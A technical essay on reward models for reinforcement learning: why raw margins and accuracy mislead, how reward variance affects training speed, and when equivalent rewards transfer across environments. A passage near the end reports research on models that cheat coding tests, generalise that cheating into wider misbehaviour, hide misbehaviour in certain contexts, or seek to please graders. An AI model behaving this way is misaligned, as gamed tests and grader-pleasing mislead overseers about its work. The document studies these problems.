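In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) decline to compare raw margins between reward models. One of their tests uses pairs of sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in the pronoun. They report the average size of the score gap between the "she" and "he" versions for each model, but warn that each model has its own scale. To compare models, they count how often each version scores higher.

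| Reward model | Average size of gap | Pairs in which "she" scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.002 | 51% |
| Skywork-8B | 1.253 | 27% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 26.975 | 65% |

Eurus looks about 22 times as biased as Skywork when bias is measured by the raw score gap. Dividing all of Eurus's scores by 100 would shrink its gap to 0.27 and reverse that comparison without changing any of its rankings. Skywork is more lopsided when we instead count how many sentences favour each pronoun. But counts don't distinguish a model that slightly favours "he" in every sentence from one that strongly favours it.

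Their caution is right for these models, whose developers used different training methods. ArmoRM, for example, combines 19 predicted ratings. If a gap of 27 were in log odds, it would mean that people prefer one pronoun by about 500 billion to one. But if two models use the standard Bradley–Terry loss with the same fixed temperature, their margins have a common unit, and a larger margin predicts a more lopsided vote.

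### Percentages, averages and peaks

A percentage rise in reward depends on where zero is. If the average goes from 5 to 7, that is a 40% rise. If 5 is added to every score, the average goes from 10 to 12, a 20% rise. If 6 is subtracted instead, it goes from −1 to 1, and a percentage makes no sense. The rise is 2 points in all three cases. Percentages are fine when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the average is then a pass rate, and zero means that no answers were correct.

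Comparing the mean rewards of two policies is safe if both answer the same prompts, but each point on a training curve may average a different batch of prompts. The curve can then rise because later prompts happen to have larger constants added to their rewards.

Claims about a peak usually concern overoptimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimising an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger "gold" model, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n. Suppose a developer reports that the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 10 from the starting policy. KL divergence depends only on the policies' probabilities, and finding the peak only requires comparing mean scores on the same prompts. Adding constants to the gold scores or rescaling them therefore changes the peak's height but not its location.

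"Reward peaks at β = 0.1" is a weaker claim because β is in units of the learned reward, so doubling that reward moves the peak to β = 0.2. If only the order of gold scores is meaningful, even the distance at which the mean gold score peaks can change, because stretching some gaps between scores can reverse which of two checkpoints has the higher mean.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred response higher. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, points out that it depends only on the sign of each margin, the difference between the two scores. As a result, 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever scale the model uses. The number of pairs needed to estimate the average margin to a fixed precision can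 grow with the square of the margins' range.

RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) mainly measures accuracy. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Ties also checks that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If two right answers score 5 and 4 and a wrong one scores 2, the gap is 2 and the spread is 1, so the model passes. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order but increases the spread to 6, so the model fails. The Ties result therefore stays the same if we add a constant to every score or multiply every score by a positive number, but it can change under other transformations that preserve the order.

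A statistic that stays the same under some change to the scores can't predict the results of a use that the change affects. For example, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't affect accuracy within prompts, but it can affect which responses are kept when filtering across prompts. *Poolwise* compared reward models trained to match each prompt's average rating with otherwise identical models trained without that target. At the larger of two model sizes, the models without the target were slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

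Accuracy also ignores the sizes of the gaps between responses, which matter for reinforcement learning.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues measure those gaps with *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's responses to a prompt. It is small when the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

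Theorem 1 concerns how long training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time is at least

constant × V^(−1/3),

where the constant depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. It holds because low variance makes the training gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly.

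Suppose three likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The order is correct, but the variance is a million times smaller, so the minimum training time is 100 times longer. Because every score shrank by the same factor, a higher learning rate and a smaller KL penalty could make up for the difference. The problem is harder to notice if the reward model also gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes. Its scores then look well spread out on a benchmark but give the policy very little to learn from.

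For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it much faster (Theorem 2). The inaccurate model scores one very good response far above the rest and can get every other comparison wrong. With N possible responses, N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs include that response, so a model that gets only those pairs right has an accuracy of 2/N, or 0.02% for 10,000 responses. Training with it still succeeds in time at most on the order of 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, which is much simpler than a language model.

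Best-of-n has no such problem, because a perfectly accurate model picks the best response however small the gaps are.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards. The table shows some of these models, with their rewards on a common scale.

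| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but with small gaps between their rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These correlations come from a handful of models, including perfectly accurate ones with low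 variance, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

The table also shows that higher accuracy has to be reported with the pairs it was measured on. On the first set of pairs, the model trained on the policy's responses is more accurate than the one trained on UltraFeedback, but on the second set it is less accurate.

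High variance alone is not enough. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not improve to the same degree.

### Raising the variance

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, turn the result into a training method. For each group of responses to a prompt, they replace the rewards with new ones that have the largest possible variance, provided that the mean stays the same, no response overtakes another and every reward stays between fixed limits. They prove that the solution has at most three distinct values: the upper limit, the lower limit and one value in between.

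Suppose four equally likely responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with limits of 0 and 10. The transformed rewards are 0, 0, 2 and 10. The mean is still 3, but the variance rises from 3.5 to 17. The order is preserved only weakly, because the two lowest responses are now tied.

Yang and colleagues combined this step with GRPO and trained a small language model with each of two reward models. After the same number of training steps, the true reward, again ArmoRM's score, was higher than with ordinary GRPO on both training and test prompts. Theorem 1 doesn't fully explain the gain, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and so gives the advantages the same spread with or without this step. But the step changes their relative sizes. In the example, they go from −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60 to −0.73, −0.73, −0.24 and 1.70, so the third response, which was neutral, is now discouraged.

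Reward variance also depends on the unit of reward, since doubling every reward quadruples the variance. Yang and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale by dividing by the standard deviation of 5,000 scores pooled from 500 prompts. This removes the dependence on the unit but makes the result depend on any constant added to each prompt's scores. Suppose a model's scores have a variance of 1 within each prompt and the same average for every prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores, with a variance of 3 across prompts, raises the pooled variance to 4, so the normalised variance within a prompt falls to 0.25. The model now appears to train a policy more slowly, although it fits the preference data equally well. Subtracting each prompt's average before pooling would prevent this.

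### How well benchmarks predict training

Malik and colleagues compared benchmark scores with results in practice. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy scored 54.1 on a set of tasks before training. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

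| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's family, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three from the policy's family, made poor on purpose | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Two from the policy's family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three from another family | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

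The benchmark identified very bad reward models, but among the first nine, a 19-point gap in scores made almost no difference after PPO. The three with the highest benchmark scores also did best in best-of-16 sampling, yet they barely improved the policy. This fits a third theorem by Razin and colleagues, that the best reward model for one starting policy can train another very slowly. But Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance in this experiment, so low variance is only one possible explanation.

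*R-Align* (2026), which tested reward models that write out reasons for their judgements, also found a weak link between accuracy and performance after training. On one dataset, the correlation was only 0.37, compared with 0.95 for a score that also took the reasons into account. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

The measured strength of the link can also depend on the metric. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with their ranking in PPO. The agreement was 0.93 by a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, but 0.37 by Spearman's rank correlation.

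Accuracy may predict training poorly because it counts every error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors speed training up. In the simplest version of their model, each response has a number that determines its probability, and training raises that number at a rate of

probability × (reward − average reward).

Suppose a mediocre response has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5, an excellent one has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the rate is 0.102 for the mediocre response and 0.008 for the excellent one. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and can stay near it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, its rate becomes −0.003 and the excellent response's rises to 0.010. This error makes the reward model less accurate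 but stops training from moving towards the mediocre response.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight each ranking error by its expected harm to a particular policy. Across three families of language models, the weighted scores usually predicted performance after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

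## Whether the same ranking of policies is enough for alignment

Weighting a reward model's errors by their effect on the trained policy makes sense if a reward matters only for the behaviour it leads to. The same idea suggests that two rewards are interchangeable for alignment if they rank all policies alike. The full argument has four premises:

1. A reward matters only through the behaviour it produces.
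2. The way a reward ranks policies determines that behaviour.
3. Expected return is the right summary of how good a policy's outcomes are.
4. The agent will act in the environment that the developer modelled.

In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the chance outcomes of an action. So if all four premises are true, these changes preserve everything that matters for alignment. But every premise has exceptions, and the worst involve S'-redistribution.

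### When the environment changes

The delivery robot climbs the stairs safely 80% of the time, for an average reward of 7. Suppose new rubber feet raise its success rate to 81%, which raises the true average reward to 7.15. A learned reward that averages 7 under the old probabilities can have any average under the new ones.

| Reward | For arriving | For falling | Average at 80% | Average at 81% |
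|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | −5 | 7 | 7.15 |
| Learned, version 1 | −2,133 | 8,567 | 7 | −100 |
| Learned, version 2 | 1,867 | −7,433 | 7 | 100 |

To find such rewards, let x be the reward for arriving, y the reward for falling, and L any average we like. Then we solve

0.8x + 0.2y = 7 and 0.81x + 0.19y = L.

These equations have a solution for every L, because the two pairs of probabilities differ. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues extends this to all states and actions at once. For any choice of target average for each action in each state, some reward is equivalent to the true one under the old probabilities and matches the targets wherever the probabilities have changed. Demonstrations from an optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert can't rule that reward out, because S'-redistribution doesn't affect either kind of behaviour.

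Skalse and Abate add that this result holds however small the change is. If the transition probabilities differ for even one action in one state, some pair of rewards that fit the data has a standard STARC distance of 1, the maximum, in the new environment.

A sensible reply is that a reward of 8,567 for falling down the stairs is implausible. The gap between x and y has to be |L − 7| / 0.01, so a small change in the probabilities can move the average far from 7 only if the rewards are huge. If the developer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the gap is at most 20 and the average can move by at most 0.2. The stairs' average under the learned reward is then between 6.8 and 7.2, close to the true 7.

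Limits on size help much less when the environment changes a lot. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right ends up going right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1 when the agent tries to go right. If each reward gives the opposite values for the matching moves left, the two are equivalent on the slippery grid. On a grid where the agent never slips, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

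This problem doesn't affect a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, because there are no steps to redistribute reward across. Changing the mix of prompts is also harmless. The problem does arise for models that use tools over many steps, where a software update can change what an action leads to.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to rule out S'-redistribution is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, but this makes shaping a problem. In its original form, shaping is safe in every environment because it uses the potential of whichever state the agent reaches. If the reward can't depend on the next state, the reward for an action includes a fixed term for the potential of the state that action used to lead to, even if the environment changes and the action now leads elsewhere.

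Suppose an agent stands between two corridors. The left one leads to a goal, where the agent's next action earns 10, and the right one leads to an empty room. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward might include shaping with potentials of 9 at the start, 10 at the goal and 0 in the empty room.

| Action | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
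| Act at the goal | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Both rewards favour going left. The learned reward is the advantage of each action in the old building, so if a builder then swaps the corridors, it still favours going left, into the empty room, while the true reward favours going right. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that using the advantage as a reward may just encourage an agent to copy the expert.

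Their method, AIRL, learns two functions together and adds them up as

f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function h absorbs the shaping, and the developer keeps only g, which depends only on the current state. In the corridor example, g would be 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, which works whichever corridor leads to the goal. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, a reward recovered this way gives the right optimal policy under any transition probabilities, as long as the training environment meets a further condition. In their experiments, AIRL's rewards still produced good or nearly good behaviour after large changes to the environment, while methods that did not account for shaping failed.

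The further condition is that the observed steps must be enough to distinguish a function of the current state from a function of the next state. This fails, for example, if an agent on a chessboard always moves one square up, down or sideways, so that it alternates between black and white squares. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 on white squares has no effect on its choices, because the changes cancel over each pair of steps from a black square (0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0). But in a new environment where the agent can stay put, it could collect an extra 0.9 at every step by staying on a black square. Letting the agent stay put during training would have ruled this reward out. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the same requirement through the rank of a matrix, which measures how much independent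 information the transition probabilities contain.

The assumption about the true reward is harder to check. People often care how an agent reaches a state, for instance whether it asked for a signature or forged one. A developer can include the method in the description of the state, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the data may not record such details.

### Learning from several environments

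Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let the reward depend on the action and collect more varied data instead. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but an expert's action probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent ones because they add up to 1 in each state. That leaves one free number per state, the potential. A second expert with the same reward but different transition probabilities, or a different discount, also leaves one free number per state. Because the two experts share a reward, they give nk equations for these 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every reward.

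The two-route example shows how observing an expert with a second discount helps rule out wrong rewards. Route one earns 0 and then 1, and route two earns 0.5 at once. Shaping with a potential of 100 at s₁, the halfway point, and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards on route one to 90 and −99. With γ = 0.9, route one still returns 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9. With γ = 0.95, it returns −4.05 instead of the true 0.95, so the shaped reward wrongly ranks route two first. Skalse and Abate prove that a new discount can make a learned reward as wrong as new transition probabilities can. But anyone who sees an expert with γ = 0.95 choose route one can reject the shaped reward. Varying the environment is usually more practical, though, because a developer can change it more easily than the expert's discount.

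*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a yes-or-no test for whether two environments differ enough, again based on the rank of a matrix. The test assumes that the developer knows both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly the test can fail with limited data.

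In their example, an agent earns 1 whenever it is in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. In the second, one action in state 0 has a tiny effect, which is enough to pass the test however small it is. But an expert who likes state 1 and one who dislikes it behave almost identically in both environments, so a learner with limited data could end up with the true reward multiplied by −1. In a third environment, where actions do control where the agent goes, using that reward lowers the agent's return by about 4.8, where earning 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

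Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the test with a measure of the difference between two environments, based on the angles between the sets of shaping changes that each allows. If the angles are large enough, a reward that fits two experts well transfers to any transition probabilities. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the environment. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that rewards depend only on the state and action and stay within fixed limits. As in the stairs example, these limits prevent a small change from causing a large error.

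Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it also matters which environments the expert visits. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. Once the rough estimate is good enough, the worst loss across the available environments after n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

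The guarantee also covers environments the expert never visited, but with an error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error comes from the part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. Villin and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the developer knows how often the expert errs. If the features leave out something people care about, the learned reward will too, even if the developer watches the expert in more environments.

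### Averages and worst cases

Suppose an agent can either bet on a fair coin or decline and take −1. One reward gives 0 for betting however the coin lands, and another gives 100 for heads and −100 for tails. The two rewards differ by S'-redistribution, so every policy has the same expected return under both. An agent that maximises expected return bets under either reward, but one that judges each option by its worst possible outcome bets under the first and declines under the second.

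A defender of expected return can answer that the rewards should already include people's dislike of bad outcomes. If tails would ruin somebody, its reward should be −1,000, not −100. The bet then averages −450, and no S'-redistribution could make it equivalent to 0. This answer follows expected utility theory, and it is a good one as long as the reward measures utility.

A learned reward can predict a person's choices correctly and still be wrong about individual outcomes. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning from behaviour assume that people are neutral about risk, although many studies have found that they aren't. Suppose a cautious person pays $1 to avoid a coin flip that wins $100 on heads and loses $100 on tails. A method that assumes risk neutrality will give the bet an average reward below −1, the reward for losing $1. That predicts the person's choice correctly, but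 the choice doesn't determine how the average splits between heads and tails. The learned reward might be −50 for heads and 40 for tails. If a developer then added a worst-case rule for safety, the agent would treat winning the bet as the outcome to guard against.

Shaping and scaling don't cause this problem when every course of behaviour starts in the same state, because they preserve the order of the complete returns. If one policy has a better worst case or median than another, it still does afterwards. A developer who cares about more than the average return therefore needs data that S'-redistribution would change. Choices between lotteries over complete courses of behaviour would be enough, because a lottery can offer heads with certainty.

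Skalse and Abate define a stricter equivalence, under which two rewards must order all lotteries over courses of behaviour from each state in the same way, including lotteries that no policy could produce. They prove that only shaping and positive scaling preserve this order.

Checking that two rewards rank policies alike in every possible environment would be a weaker test. In one example, two rewards are zero except when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. The first reward is then 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves on, and the second is the reverse. In every environment, both rewards rank policies by how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less. The two rankings therefore always match, even though the first reward is higher for staying and the second is higher for moving on.

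### What training leaves behind

The ranking of policies determines which policy is best, but training may not reach that policy. We have seen that rescaling a reward changes the result of KL-regularised training unless β changes too, and that a correctly ordered reward with small gaps can make learning very slow.

If two rewards rank all policies alike, their expected returns satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b, so the direction that improves one fastest also improves the other fastest. An algorithm that followed this direction exactly, with no penalty, would take the same path under both rewards and differ only in speed. If training stopped early, swapping one reward for the other would therefore matter no more than changing the learning rate.

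Real algorithms estimate the direction from samples, and equivalent rewards can differ greatly in how noisy the samples are. Suppose action A always earns 1 and action B is the coin bet. If the bet gives 0 either way, an agent that tries each action once will see that A is better. If the bet gives 100 or −100, the same agent will prefer B half the time. It would need to try B about 40,000 times to bring the standard error of B's average reward down to 0.5, half the gap between the two actions' expected rewards.

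Policies can also tie, and then something other than the reward determines which one training produces. Suppose two responses both earn 1 and start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while a third earns 0 and starts at 0.6. In the simple model of training that Shang and colleagues used, the training signal for each response is proportional to its current probability. By the time the average reward reaches 0.92, the first response has a probability of about 0.82 and the second about 0.09. The first has gone from three times as likely as the second to nine times as likely, although both earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similarly simple model to study how the starting model affects what reinforcement learning produces, and includes these rich-get-richer dynamics among its main ideas.

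Ties matter for alignment because two policies can behave identically in training and differently elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat to pass the tests. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in other settings too. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The tests rewarded cheating in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Such fixes call for caution, because *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only in particular contexts.

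A model that passes tests to help the user can also be hard to distinguish from one that passes them to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates the two by training the model on documents which imply that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, then checking whose preference the model follows. The preferences need to conflict because a model that switches to a coding style after coming to believe that its grader prefers it may think that users prefer it too.

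*Physics of RL*, an online essay, offers a possible reason why training might produce models that try to please the grader. In its mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over behaviours that earn reward without being aimed at it. With enough variety, this can happen even if reward-seeking is rare at the start. Intuitively, a habit that works on one kind of task is reinforced only there, while trying to work out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on every kind of task.

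This work is evidence against the claim that a ranking of policies determines behaviour, but it doesn't show that equivalent rewards produce different dispositions. The experiments varied the instructions, the model's beliefs and the range of tasks, rather than replacing one reward with an equivalent one. A direct test would train the same starting model many times on each of two equivalent rewards, and compare how the resulting models behave on unfamiliar tasks. There is some reason to expect a difference, because a shaped reward gives extra reward for individual steps, and a model that has learned to seek reward might pursue these extra rewards in a new task where they no longer cancel.

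The premise holds if we count every situation the model will ever meet as part of the environment. Two policies that behave differently in any of those situations would then count as different policies, and the reward could rank them. But the reward would have to be right in situations nobody has trained or tested the model on, so the argument would depend even more on the developer having modelled the environment correctly.

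### Reading a reward

Rewards also have uses besides determining behaviour. Some of these depend on the zero of the scale, such as filtering by a threshold or comparing an action with shutdown. People also inspect learned rewards for mistakes before training an agent on them, and equivalent rewards can differ greatly in how easy they are to read.

For example, a 10 × 10 grid might have four actions per square and a goal in one corner, where any action earns 10 and ends the episode. The reward table has 400 entries, all but four of them zero. If we shape this reward with the best achievable value of each square, every optimal move earns 0 and every other move gets a penalty that depends on the distance to the goal. The table now has 216 penalties, and the original 10 no longer appears. If the learned reward also contained an error, such as a bonus for walking through a flower bed, an auditor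 could easily spot it in the first table but would probably miss it in the second.

An even less informative reward always exists. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) studies experts who choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. It shows that the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is a reward equivalent to the true one. For an expert who goes left 88% of the time and right 12%, this reward is −0.13 for left and −2.12 for right. It gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the discount and transition probabilities stay the same. But someone reading it would learn only that the expert usually goes left, not why.

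Readers can deal with shaping by agreeing on which equivalent reward to look at. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy leaves only one candidate. A common choice is to give one reference action, such as doing nothing, a reward of zero in every state. The resulting numbers are easy to interpret if doing nothing is neutral, but misleading otherwise. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposed converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before people look at it. On the grid, that could mean searching for the potential that sets the most entries to zero, which would bring back the first table.

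No such conversion can undo S'-redistribution. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the delivery robot's reward discourages falling. The original reward does, because it penalises a fall. But the equivalent reward gives a flat 7 for taking the stairs, whether or not the robot falls, and simplifying it won't reveal the original penalty.
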